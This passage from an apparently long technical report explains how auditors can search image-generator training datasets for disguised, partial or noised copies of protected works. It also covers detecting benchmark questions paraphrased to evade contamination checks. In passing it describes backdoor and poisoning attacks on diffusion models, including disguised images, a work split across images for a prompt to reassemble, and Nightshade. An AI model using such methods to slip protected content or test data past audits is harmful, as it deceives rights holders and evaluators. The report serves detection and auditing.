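An audit therefore needs both searches, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an encoder divides a picture into four regions (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) and keeps one number for each, and a copy-detection network produces a two-number descriptor for each picture. The auditor's thresholds are a latent distance of at most 0.5 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

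| Image | Latent | Distance to work | Descriptor | Cosine similarity to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected work | (1, 0, 2, −1) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Mirrored copy | (0, 1, −1, 2) | 4.47 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Disguised image | (1.1, 0.1, 1.9, −0.9) | 0.2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Unrelated photograph | (−1, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

The disguised image differs from the work by 0.1 in each region, so its distance is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2, well within the threshold. The mirrored copy has the same four numbers as the work with left and right swapped, and in the latent search it is further from the work than the unrelated photograph is. The descriptors rank the two images the other way around, with a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for the mirrored copy and 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 for the disguised image.

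Which searches flag an image also helps the auditor decide what to do next. An image flagged by both searches is probably a plain copy, which the auditor can confirm by looking at it. An image flagged only by the descriptor search is probably an altered copy or a similar photograph, and looking at it will usually show which. Images flagged only by the latent search need decoding, because disguised images and chance matches both look like some other picture and can't be told apart by eye.

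### Searching a hundred million images

Copy detection already works at the scale of a real training set. In May 2026, the company Jasper released MONET, a set of 103.8 million images for training text-to-image models. Aubin and colleagues assembled it from 2.9 billion image-text pairs, including large parts of LAION's English collection, and searched it for duplicates because repeated images make a model more likely to memorise them.

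Aubin and colleagues began by looking for exact matches of web links and by comparing perceptual hashes, which are 64-bit fingerprints of the rough pattern of light and dark in an image. Two fingerprints that differ in only a few bits usually belong to the same image, saved at another size or compression level. But mirroring or cropping an image changes its fingerprint a great deal, and unrelated products photographed on a white background can have nearly the same one. They therefore ran SSCD on the remaining images, about 117 million.

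Comparing every pair among 117 million images would take nearly seven quadrillion comparisons, so Aubin and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour index, which finds the closest vectors to a query without checking all of them. A common type sorts the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters nearest to the query, which is fast but can miss a match in another cluster. They retrieved 64 neighbours for each image, which left about 7.5 billion pairs, and grouped together all pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75. From each group they kept the image with the highest resolution and, where needed, the better score for visual appeal. This removed 5.22 million images.

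To check the threshold, they inspected sample pairs at different levels of similarity. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, such as crops, mirrored versions and copies with watermarks, while pairs below it were related but different pictures. There were exceptions, though. Two bar charts made from the same template, with different titles and unrelated data, had a similarity of 0.92, and two images of quotations with the same portrait but different words scored 0.91. Someone auditing a dataset for a copyrighted chart or poster should therefore expect false matches even at very high similarity.

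Removing duplicates also affects what an audit can find. Aubin and colleagues kept only one image from each group of duplicates, so an auditor may find a cropped or retouched version of a work instead of the original. Deduplication would also have reduced many copies of a disguised image to one, but it would not have linked that image to the work hidden in it unless the copy detector responded to the hidden content.

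MONET comes with much of what an auditor needs. Each image has an SSCD descriptor, and Aubin and colleagues published nearest-neighbour indexes for these and for two other kinds of descriptor. The 512-number SSCD descriptors for the whole dataset take up about 213 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Kim and colleagues trained small networks to produce descriptors of as few as 64 numbers, which would reduce this to about 27 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy.

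Each image also comes with a latent from the autoencoder of SANA, an image generator. To audit a model trained with that encoder, an auditor can download the latents, encode the protected work in the same way and compute its distance to each of the 103.8 million latents, without re-encoding the dataset. The latents have no index, but a search for one work can go through them all. If they take up as much space per image as those in *minit2i_dcae*, they come to about 1.9 terabytes. A careful auditor would also re-encode a random sample of images to check that the published latents belong to them, because a model trained directly on the latents learns from them even if they don't match the image files.

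For a model with a different encoder, the auditor has to encode all the images again. As a rough guide to the computing time, Aubin and colleagues spent about 175,000 GPU hours on MONET, of which 2 to 3%, or roughly 3,500 to 5,300 hours, went to computing the descriptors and latents. At the same rate, a dataset the size of LAION-5B would take about 56 times as long. Large companies and well-funded litigants could afford this, but most artists could not.

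Jasper runs a free public page where artists can search MONET for visible copies of their work. Users upload a picture, choose a type of descriptor and see up to 50 of the nearest images. The page searches descriptors, not latents, so it probably wouldn't find a disguised copy.

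## Confirming a suspect by decoding it

The latent search produces a list of suspects, but the auditor can't tell much from how they look. The second step of Lu and colleagues' test is to decode each suspect's latent and look at the resulting picture.

### Why decoding can reveal the hidden picture

Write Dec for the decoder, x_c for the protected work and x_d for a disguised image. The argument runs as follows:

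1. A good autoencoder returns an ordinary picture nearly unchanged, so Dec(E(x_c)) ≈ x_c.
2. A disguised image has nearly the same latent as the work, so E(x_d) ≈ E(x_c).
3. Decoding the disguised image's latent therefore gives something close to the work: Dec(E(x_d)) ≈ x_c.

The conclusion also requires the decoder to turn nearly equal latents into nearly equal pictures, an assumption Lu and colleagues leave unstated. This is reasonable for these autoencoders. During training, the encoder outputs a small range for each number in the latent, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The decoder therefore has to learn to return the same picture for slightly different latents.

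The toy encoder from earlier, which compresses three pixels into 0.1a + 0.1b + 0.8c, gives the protected work (0.9, 0.9, 0.5) and the disguised image (0.1, 0.1, 0.7) the same latent, 0.58. A decoder can return only one picture for 0.58. If it learned from pictures like the protected work, it returns the work, (0.9, 0.9, 0.5), for both images.

An auditor can check the first premise by decoding the protected work itself. Some works, such as those with tiny lettering, come back slightly damaged. The damaged version is then the right one to compare suspects with, because a disguised image would come back with the same damage.

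This step takes little computation, since it needs only one pass through the autoencoder's encoder and one through its decoder, and doesn't use the diffusion model. If a dataset comes with precomputed latents, as MONET does, the auditor can decode those directly.

### What came out of the decoder

Lu and colleagues show decoded versions of nine disguised images, three for each kind of hidden content. Photographs of plain bottles decoded to images with the letter A, line drawings of houses to *Sunflowers* paintings, and watercolours to images in the style of *The Starry Night*. The researchers judged the results by eye and did not measure how close the decoded images were to the protected works.

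These images were already known to be disguised. The harder part of an audit is deciding whether an image is disguised, and decoding helps less with this than it seems to.

### How much the second step adds

The similarity search and the decoding use the same encoder, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. The decoded picture depends on the suspect only through its latent, which the search has already compared with the copyrighted work's latent. If the two latents were identical, the auditor would know the result of decoding in advance. Both steps can also fail if the auditor uses the wrong encoder, because a disguised image will probably have an unremarkable latent and decode to a picture that looks like itself.

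Decoding is more useful when the search threshold is too loose. A distance combines thousands of differences into one number, so it doesn't show where in the picture they are. Suppose the protected work is a photograph with a small logo, and its latent has 4,096 numbers. One suspect's latent differs from the work's by 0.1 at every position. Another's differs by 1 at 41 positions and matches everywhere else. Both distances are about 6.4. Those 41 positions describe about 1% of the picture, which could be where the logo is. The first suspect would probably decode to the photograph with its logo, and the second to the photograph without it.

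Decoding also rules out chance matches. If a search for a logo on a white background flags a photograph of a teapot on white, the decoder will return the teapot. An auditor who can decode suspects with little compute can therefore use a looser similarity threshold, which reduces the risk of missing a disguised image that only roughly matches the work.

The other benefit of decoding is that it produces a picture. A normalised distance of 0.3 means nothing to an artist or a judge, but anyone can compare a decoded image with a painting. But someone who expects a resemblance may see one in a murky picture. A sensible precaution is to mix the decoded suspects with decoded innocent images and ask a person who doesn't know which are which to pick out any that resemble the work.

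### A version that doesn't need the protected work

An image that looks different from a protected work but has nearly the same latent must, as explained earlier, be one that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. An auditor can therefore look for images that change when encoded and decoded, without knowing which work they might hide. This is a reference-free test, whereas the two-step test is reference-based. Lu and colleagues flag an image x when its reconstruction error reaches a threshold ζ:

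D₁(Dec(E(x)), x) ≥ ζ.

D₁ is the measure of visual difference used in the definition of a disguised image. If we count only pixel differences in the toy example, the work has an error of 0. The disguised image's pixels change by 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, so its error is the average of these changes, 0.6.

Lu and colleagues tested this on the same disguised images as in the latent search, again mixed with their base images or with 100 random photographs. For each kind of content, they set ζ to the lowest error of any disguised image of that kind. This guarantees that the test catches every disguised image, so its accuracy depends on how many innocent images it also flags.

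| | Symbol (letter A) | Content (*Sunflowers*) | Style (*Starry Night*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error of disguised images | 0.0856 | 0.1632 | 0.2667 |
| Threshold ζ | 0.0703 | 0.1412 | 0.2506 |
| Mean error of base images | 0.0502 | 0.0256 | 0.0551 |
| Base images wrongly flagged | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AUC against base images | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean error of 100 random photographs | 0.0655 | 0.0655 | 0.0655 |
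| Random photographs wrongly flagged | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| AUC against random photographs | 0.755 | 0.9933 | 1 |

The test worked well for the paintings and the style, where decoding changes the whole picture. For the paintings, the AUC of 0.9933 means that the disguised image had the higher error in 298 of 300 pairs. These figures are rough because the test used so few images, and a later section discusses how reliable they are.

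The letter was much harder to detect because each disguised image shares its background with the picture it hides. The decoder returns a photograph of a bottle as the same photograph with a letter on it, so only the area of the letter adds to the error. If a letter covers a twentieth of the picture and changes the brightness there by 0.5, it raises the average pixel difference by only 0.025. In the experiment, hiding the letter raised the mean error by about 0.035, from 0.0502 to 0.0856. Errors for ordinary photographs vary by more than that, so 42 of the 100 exceeded the threshold. One of the plain bottle photographs had a higher error than two of the four disguised images.

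A further problem is that someone who doesn't know what is hidden in a dataset has to choose a single threshold ζ. At 0.1412 the test would catch all the disguised paintings and styles and flag 2 of the 100 photographs, but it would miss every disguised letter. The four letter images average 0.0856 and the lowest is 0.0703, so none can be above about 0.13. At 0.0703 the test would catch all ten disguised images but also flag 42 of the photographs.

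Lu and colleagues describe the test as a way to clean any dataset, and it suits that purpose better than auditing. A developer who wants to avoid training on disguised images can discard 2% of a collection without looking at it. An auditor would have to examine the same 2% without a protected work to compare the images to.

In a single small trial, Lu and colleagues altered disguised images of the letter to pass this check, and textual inversion no longer learned the letter from them.

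### Generated images have unusually low errors

Reconstruction error is also used in image forensics, where a low value is the suspicious one. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) uses it to tell images made by latent diffusion models from real photographs. The autoencoder can reproduce a generated image very accurately because the image came out of a decoder, whereas a real photograph contains detail that the decoder can't quite produce.

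A test of the method used 1,000 images from each of seven generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and 1,000 real images from LAION-5B. The method ran every image through three autoencoders and kept the lowest of the three reconstruction errors. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the real images, it caught between 96.3% and 99.9% of the generated ones, depending on the generator. It needed no training.

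In a modern dataset, generated pictures should have the lowest reconstruction errors, ordinary photographs somewhat higher ones, and most disguised images the highest. The comparison with AEROBLADE suggests several ways to improve the test for disguised images, none of which Lu and colleagues tried.

The reconstruction error depends partly on how complex the image is. Ricker and colleagues cut images into patches and estimated each patch's complexity from its file size after heavy compression. In real images, more complex patches had higher errors, while plain areas of one colour were reconstructed almost perfectly. This probably explains why the base images for the *Sunflowers* test, which were simple line drawings over blurred paintings, had a mean error of only 0.0256, against 0.0655 for random photographs. An error of 0.07 might be normal for a photograph of a forest but suspicious for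 a line drawing, so it would make sense to compare each image with others of similar complexity rather than use a single threshold.

Ricker and colleagues also mapped the error region by region instead of averaging it over the whole picture. In real photographs that a generator had partly repainted, the repainted areas stood out because their errors were lower. A similar map might reveal a hidden letter as a small area of high error in a photograph that is otherwise reconstructed well, a case the average misses.

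The results also depend on how the difference between images is measured. Ricker and colleagues got their best results with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures and matches human judgement better than pixel differences do. Across the seven generators, LPIPS had an average precision between 0.957 and 0.998, while plain squared pixel error had only 0.534 to 0.886. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 in their setup. Lu and colleagues used a mixture of pixel and structural differences, so LPIPS might separate disguised images better.

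The AEROBLADE results also show how much the choice of autoencoder matters. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, average precision was 0.992 with that generator's own autoencoder, 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 2's and 0.543 with Kandinsky 2.1's. Detecting disguised images probably depends on the right autoencoder at least as much, so a low error under a different one doesn't rule out that an image is disguised.

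### Newer autoencoders change what counts as a high error

The usual measure of an autoencoder's accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is −10 · log₁₀(MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error. An MSE of 0.01, or a typical pixel error of 0.1, gives 20 dB. Each additional 10 dB means the MSE is ten times smaller.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, measured a reconstruction quality of 23.53 dB for the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, at 256 by 256 pixels. Lu (2026), in *LoopVAE*, reports 32.80 dB on the same images at the same size for the autoencoder of FLUX.1, a generator released in 2024. (This is not the Lu who led the disguise experiments.) The 9.27 dB difference means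 the squared error is roughly eight times smaller, and the typical pixel error falls from about 0.067 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the gain probably comes from weaker compression, since FLUX.1 keeps 16 numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels and the original Stable Diffusion keeps four.

The two figures come from different papers, and the older one is uncertain. *GuaVAE* (2026) reports 26.91 dB for the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, which would make the improvement about fourfold.

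A more accurate autoencoder should make the reference-free test work better. It reconstructs ordinary photographs with smaller errors, while a disguised image's error comes mostly from the difference between the picture it shows and the one it decodes to, so it shouldn't shrink much. But the published thresholds would no longer apply, and the experiments didn't include one of these newer autoencoders.

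Newer autoencoders aren't always more accurate, because developers sometimes give up accuracy to make the latents easier for a generator to learn from. *GuaVAE* reports that retraining the Stable Diffusion autoencoder this way improved the generated pictures but lowered the autoencoder's PSNR from 26.91 to 25.38 dB. *i1* (2026) lists 27.96 dB for VA-VAE, which was designed with the same aim, and 31.46 dB for the FLUX.2 autoencoder. PSNR also varies with the strength of compression within a single family. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) range from 29.69 to 35.90 dB. An auditor therefore has to measure the normal error for each autoencoder, on pictures similar to those in the dataset.

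The kind of picture matters most for images with a lot of small text, where thin strokes are easily lost. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) compares six autoencoders on ImageNet and on a private collection of documents, slides, posters and synthetic paragraphs, also at 256 by 256 pixels:

| Autoencoder | ImageNet photographs (dB) | Text-rich images (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 31.22 | 29.93 |
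| Wan2.1 | 31.29 | 26.77 |
| Cosmos | 32.23 | 30.62 |
| FLUX.1 | 32.84 | 32.65 |
| Hunyuan | 33.21 | 32.83 |
| Qwen-Image | 33.42 | 36.63 |

Wan2.1's squared error is almost three times as large on text as on photographs, while FLUX.1's barely changes. But FLUX.1 also does poorly on harder text. *KVAE* (Shutkin, Parkhomenko and colleagues, 2026) lists only 26.24 dB for it on a benchmark of 3,042 document images. *i1* shows examples of VA-VAE visibly distorting written characters, and suggests that VA-VAE was trained on too few images containing text. A reference-free test would therefore tend to flag scanned pages, posters and charts even when they contain no hidden content.

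A generator's training doesn't use the decoder, so an auditor can choose the most accurate one available for the generator's encoder and get fewer false alarms. Qwen-Image's developers kept Wan2.1's encoder fixed and retrained only the decoder, partly on images with a lot of text. This raised the PSNR on text-rich images from 26.77 to 36.63 dB, a squared error nearly ten times smaller. The private test collection may resemble the training images, which would inflate the result. According to Lee and colleagues, Stability AI has released two retrained decoders for the original Stable Diffusion.

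### Pictures that artists have protected

False alarms from the tools that artists use to protect their work are harder to handle, because these tools work in much the same way as a disguise. PhotoGuard, which protects photographs against AI editing, moves a picture's latent as Glaze does, but towards any chosen target. Mist does something similar and also makes the noise in the picture harder for a diffusion model to predict. With each tool, the latent no longer describes the picture accurately, so the decoder returns something different.

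*IMPRESS* (2023) studies how well protection such as Glaze holds up. In its example of a Monet painting, a latent diffusion model reconstructed the original roughly unchanged but noticeably altered the version protected with Glaze. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) disputes how well the IMPRESS method removes the protection in practice, but describes the same finding about reconstruction.

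Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, compared protected and unprotected pictures of faces, cats and sheep with their decoded versions. All four protection methods they tried increased the difference between a picture and its decoded version. For faces, the LPIPS difference rose from 0.0324 without protection to 0.1189 with AdvDM, one of the four methods. AdvDM aims to make noise prediction harder, not to move the latent to any particular place, so even protection that isn't directed at the encoder can make an image look suspicious.

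Lee and colleagues report a reconstruction quality of 19.67 dB for the Stable Diffusion autoencoder on images protected with PhotoGuard. This is about 4 dB below their figure for ordinary photographs, so the squared error is about 2.4 times as large. Their scores for PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze together measure how badly the protection spoils AI edits of a picture, not reconstruction. For images protected with Mist or Glaze, they show only example reconstructions, and the Stable Diffusion autoencoder does poorly on both in those examples.

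These errors could easily be large enough to trigger the reference-free test, although no published study has run it on protected artworks and disguised images together. The false alarms would be concentrated in the collections where an audit matters most to artists. The 12 million works copied from Cara, for example, probably include many that their creators had protected. A developer who used the test to clean such a collection would discard much of the protected art, and many of the artists would welcome that. But an auditor would have to sort through it.

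Looking at the decoded picture helps to some extent in telling protected images from disguised ones. A painting protected with Glaze should decode to a recognisable but altered version of itself, whereas a well-disguised image decodes to a different picture. This test is unreliable for tools that aim at an unrelated target. A Nightshade image of a dog, for example, may well decode to something that looks like a cat, and PhotoGuard can have a similar effect, depending on the target. In these cases the auditor can only compare the decoded picture with the works it might be copying.

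## Cases the two-step test cannot detect

The two-step test finds an image only if the auditor's encoder gives it a latent close to that of the protected work. It fails when the developer trained with a different encoder or with none. It also fails when the training data contain the work in a form that doesn't depend on an encoder, such as separate pieces of a picture or a paraphrase of a text.

### Which encoder the developer used

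If the test uses a different encoder from the one an image was disguised for, the image's latent is probably unremarkable, so neither step detects it. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) found that the effects of protective changes to images carry over better between generators with similar encoders, although the less similar generator in its test also differed in other parts. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) did report some effect on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different encoder from the one the changes were made for, but called the result inconclusive.

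Both papers studied images meant to spoil a generator's learning, and almost any large error in the latent is enough to do that. A disguised image has to produce one particular latent, so it probably depends even more on having the right encoder.

The search requires the model's encoder. This is a small problem for an auditor of an open model, whose developer publishes the encoder. For a closed model, the auditor can repeat the search with every public encoder that the developer might have used, but must encode the whole dataset again for each one. If the developer trained a private encoder, the auditor lacks the encoder that the search needs.

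### Autoencoders that keep more numbers

Some newer encoders, such as FLUX.1's, encode an image into four times as many numbers as the original Stable Diffusion encoder does. Someone building a disguised image therefore has 12 adjustable pixel values for each latent number that must match, down from 48.

An image still has more pixel values to adjust than latent values to match, so the larger latent doesn't rule out disguised images. Based on the sizes alone, it should make them harder to build, because matching more values will usually take more visible changes. Lu and colleagues ran their main experiments with an encoder of the original kind, and no published test is known to have used the newer ones. The two-step test works the same way for both kinds, but the auditor needs a new threshold for each.

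### Generators built on a recognition network

A more radical design replaces the encoder with a network trained to recognise what pictures show. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of DINOv2, a network Meta had trained on unlabelled images, fixed and trained a separate decoder to turn its output back into pictures. The generator learns from DINOv2's output just as a latent diffusion model learns from latents. The decoded pictures scored slightly better for realism than those from the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder.

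DINOv2's latents contain much more information about the subject of a picture than Stable Diffusion's do. When Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph, it was right 84.5% of the time using DINOv2's latents and 8% of the time using Stable Diffusion's. Two photographs of the same landmark are therefore probably closer together under DINOv2, so an auditor should expect more chance matches.

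It is unclear whether anyone could build a disguised image for such a generator. DINOv2 describes a 256 by 256 image with 256 lists of 768 numbers, or 196,608 numbers in total. The picture itself has exactly as many, so the argument that many pictures must share each latent no longer applies. But a network can still be sensitive to patterns that people barely notice. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports results suggesting that small calculated changes to a picture shift DINOv2's output, and shift it further in larger versions of the network. Making the whole output match the output for another picture is much harder than shifting it, and no one is known to have tried this with this kind of generator.

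The two-step test should still work here. DINOv2 is public, and an auditor who can't get the developer's decoder can train another, since the generator is trained without the decoder. The decoding step needs more care, because a decoder trained only on exact DINOv2 outputs, unlike an ordinary decoder, doesn't learn to return nearly the same picture for slightly different latents. Zheng and colleagues therefore added noise to those outputs while training their decoder.

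*Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) compresses DINOv2's output into a much shorter latent, so many pictures may again share the same latent. Its decoder still worked well with a little random noise in the latent, but the pictures began to degrade at a noise strength of about 0.2. Beyond that, they degraded faster than when the same noise was added to the uncompressed output. An auditor could therefore rely on decoding for close matches, but a rough match might decode to something unrecognisable even if the image does hide the work.

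### Generators without an encoder

Some recent generators learn directly from pixels, as the earliest diffusion models did. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, a survey of this work by Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), attributes the renewed interest to the details that autoencoders lose, such as fine textures, sharp edges and small text. The generator can't recover these details once the encoder has discarded them.

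The quality gap with latent models has become small. Quality is usually measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. *PixelDiT* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports an FID of 1.61 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. In the same comparison, the original latent diffusion model scores 3.60, and the best latent model, which uses a representation autoencoder like the one described above, scores 1.13. PixelDiT can also generate pictures of about 1024 by 1024 pixels from text.

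A pixel-space generator has no encoder for a disguised image to exploit. It learns from the picture a person would see, so an image that looks like a bottle teaches it about bottles. For these generators, searching by appearance is the right way to look for whole copies. An auditor who ran the two-step test with some popular encoder might still find a disguised image, but the finding would be misleading because the generator could not have learned the hidden picture from it.

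Experiments with protective changes to pictures support the idea that the encoder is the weak point. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) altered pictures slightly to disrupt image editing by three latent models and three pixel-space models. With the largest changes they allowed, FID, which measured how far the edited pictures were from normal ones, rose from 44 to 225 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but changed by no more than 2 points for any pixel-space model. They attribute the difference to the encoder, citing earlier work in which a change to the picture became up to ten times as large in the latent. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after finding that altering latents directly, which bypasses the encoder, made the attack much less effective.

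PixelDiT still uses a fixed encoder during training, though. Its main training objective uses only pixels, but a second one encourages the model's internal representation of each picture to agree with DINOv2's. A picture altered to mislead DINOv2 could therefore still influence the training a little. This seems unlikely to teach the model a hidden picture, since the main objective trains it on the true pixels, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

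### An encoder trained to resist small changes

A developer who wants to keep using a latent diffusion model can also make its encoder harder to fool. Lee and colleagues did this with the Stable Diffusion autoencoder and called the result SRL-VAE. For each training image, they search for a small change that degrades the decoded image as much as possible. They then train the encoder, with the decoder fixed, so that the altered image decodes to something close to the original. An added loss term keeps the latents of unaltered images close to their previous values, so existing generators can use the new encoder without retraining.

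SRL-VAE was tested against Nightshade, a tool that gives a picture of one thing the latent of another. A generator was trained further on 10,000 pictures, some of them altered with Nightshade, and an attack counted as successful if the generated picture no longer matched its prompt. With the original encoder, attacks succeeded even when few of the pictures were altered. With SRL-VAE, the success rate stayed low as the share of altered pictures increased, and also when the changes were larger than any used in its training. In one example, the altered pictures made the original model draw a car when asked for a cake, while the model with SRL-VAE still drew a cake.

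Disguised images and Nightshade images both work by pulling a picture's latent towards another picture's, so SRL-VAE should weaken disguised images too. Lee and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' work as an example of such attacks, but did not test any disguised images. Some disguised images differ from their base picture more than a typical protective change does, and someone could build new ones specifically for SRL-VAE. The new images would probably need more visible changes, but they may still be possible.

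SRL-VAE also complicates an audit because a generator may use it with the original decoder and latent format, so an auditor could easily assume that the original encoder was used in training. The search would then flag disguised images from which the generator had learned only the visible content. Comparing the two encoders could still help an auditor find altered images without needing the protected work, since their latents are nearly the same for ordinary pictures but should differ for altered ones. No one is known to have tried this, and it would presumably also flag pictures that artists had protected with tools like Glaze.

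### A work split across several images

The test would miss the remaining cases even with the right encoder. One is the attack from *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, described earlier, which spreads the elements of a protected picture across several training images and uses a prompt to reassemble them.

The latent search misses images that copy only part of a work because it compares whole pictures. In the earlier example, the encoder keeps one number for each of four regions, and the protected work has the latent (1, 0, 2, −1). An image with the same top-left corner and unrelated content elsewhere might have the latent (1, 2, 0, 1). Its distance from the work is √12, or about 3.5, which is close to the unrelated photograph's distance of 4. Decoding doesn't help either, because nothing is hidden in the image and it looks the same afterward. Comparing latents region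 by region would find the matching corner, but it would also find every picture whose corner is similar by coincidence.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CopyrightShield*, developed a detector for this attack that works backwards from the model's output. It needs the trained model, the training images and a generated picture that copies the protected work. The detector relies on their finding that a model memorises where in the picture an element appears as well as what it looks like. When they turned the training images in different directions, the model no longer memorised them. The scoring has four steps:

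1. One network finds each element named in the prompt, and another traces its outline.
2. The copy detector SSCD compares each training image with the generated picture, but only inside the outlined area.
3. The program estimates how far training on that image pushed the model towards reproducing the element. It does so from the model's gradients, which describe how the weights respond to a given image.
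4. The program puts the scores on a common scale and flags an image if its score for any element reaches a threshold.

Guo and colleagues tried this on a collection of Pokémon pictures and on a mixture of web images and Midjourney-generated images. They ran 20 experiments on each, using a different picture as the protected work each time, and made 5%, 10% or 15% of the training images part of the attack. The table shows the results at 10% alongside those of D-TRAK, the best of three general methods for tracing a model's output to its training images. Recall is the share of attack images that the detector flagged, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

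| Collection | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | D-TRAK | 0.584 | 0.492 | 0.534 |
| Pokémon | CopyrightShield | 0.768 | 0.596 | 0.671 |
| Web images and Midjourney | D-TRAK | 0.608 | 0.475 | 0.533 |
| Web images and Midjourney | CopyrightShield | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.691 |

CopyrightShield did clearly better than D-TRAK but still missed about 40% of the attack images. These results may slightly overstate its performance, because Guo and colleagues tried three thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1 on the same tests.

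The precision of 0.883 also depends on attack images being common. It implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the non-attack images. In a collection of a million images with only 100 attack images, the same rates would give about 57 correct flags and more than 8,000 false ones. An auditor would have to check every flagged image, although this is easier than with disguised images because each attack image visibly shows part of the work.

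Guo and colleagues also used the scores to retrain the model with a penalty against copying. On the web images, this reduced the share of generated pictures that copied the protected work from 51.9% to 21.7%, again with 10% of the training images in the attack. They say they don't know how well their method works on real copyrighted pictures, as opposed to collections designed for the experiment, or on new kinds of attack. They tested it against the only attack of its kind they knew of. The detector also needs an infringing output to start from, so an auditor can't use it to search a dataset for a work that the model hasn't yet been seen to copy.

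### Training on noisy pictures

A model can also learn from images corrupted by random noise. Lu and colleagues mention independent work by Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024) that trains latent diffusion models on such data. As with disguised images, the training images need not look like what the model later generates. Lu and colleagues think this approach could allow an even stronger form of disguised infringement, because the copyrighted information could survive even in corrupted latents.

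This is possible because training a diffusion model already involves adding noise. When independent noises are combined, the squares of their strengths add, so noise of strength 3 followed by noise of strength 4 has a total strength of 5. A picture that already has noise of strength 3 can therefore replace the clean picture wherever training calls for strength 5, as long as the training method accounts for the existing noise. Fine detail, which models normally learn at low noise levels, is harder to learn this way.

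The latent search would miss a heavily noised copy. If the noise is five times as strong as the numbers in the protected work's latent, the copy's distance from the work is about five times the length of that latent. Two unrelated latents of equal length would typically be only about 1.4 lengths apart. Decoding the copy would return noise. The reference-free test might flag it, since autoencoders are poor at reproducing fine random detail, but that wouldn't show which work had been copied.

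Comparing the directions of the two latents, as suggested earlier for recoloured copies, might work better, because random noise mostly cancels out when the comparison adds up thousands of numbers. In this example, the cosine similarity between the copy and the work would be about 0.2. For unrelated random latents with 4,096 numbers, it would rarely fall outside the range from -0.05 to 0.05. Real latents share patterns, so the true margin would be smaller. Lu and colleagues did not test any detector on noised pictures, so this calculation shows only that a search could work. With light noise, the picture is still recognisable and an ordinary search by appearance should find it.

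### Paraphrased text

The two-step test also cannot detect protected text in a language model's training data, because a language model has nothing like the image encoder. Its input is a sequence of word fragments that a program can turn back into exactly the same text, so two different passages never become the same training example. But a developer may have trained on a paraphrase, which a search for matching wording will miss.

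Researchers have studied this problem mainly because of benchmarks, whose scores mean little if the test questions were in the training data. The usual check looks for long runs of identical text. OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model to reword test questions until such a check no longer found them. In one maths problem, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day".

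Training Llama 2 13B, an open language model, on the reworded questions raised its score from 28.7% to 95.3% on the maths benchmark GSM-8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training on the original questions raised the scores to 100%.

Yang and colleagues proposed a detector with two steps, much like the one for images:

1. An embedding model turns each test question and each training text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search finds the training texts closest to each question.
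2. A strong language model, such as GPT-4, reads each pair and judges whether one is a rewording of the other.

The second step matters because a search by meaning alone needs a threshold, and a poorly chosen one either misses paraphrases or flags many harmless texts. In one example, the search could hardly distinguish a reworded history question from other questions about the same subject. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same weakness and calls the combined method significantly better than earlier ones. The judge also adds more than decoding does in the image test, because it reads the texts themselves and can correct the search's mistakes, while decoding works from the same latent as the search.

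The judge can't detect a paraphrase that the search didn't pass on. Translations are a particular problem because most embedding models assign quite different vectors to a sentence and its translation. Yang and colleagues say that only a model trained on several languages can detect translations.

One detector found reworded versions of 8 to 18% of the questions in the programming benchmark HumanEval in two widely used training collections, RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data. It also found reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval questions in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote. This overlap may be unintentional, since a model that has seen the benchmark can reproduce its questions in slightly different words.

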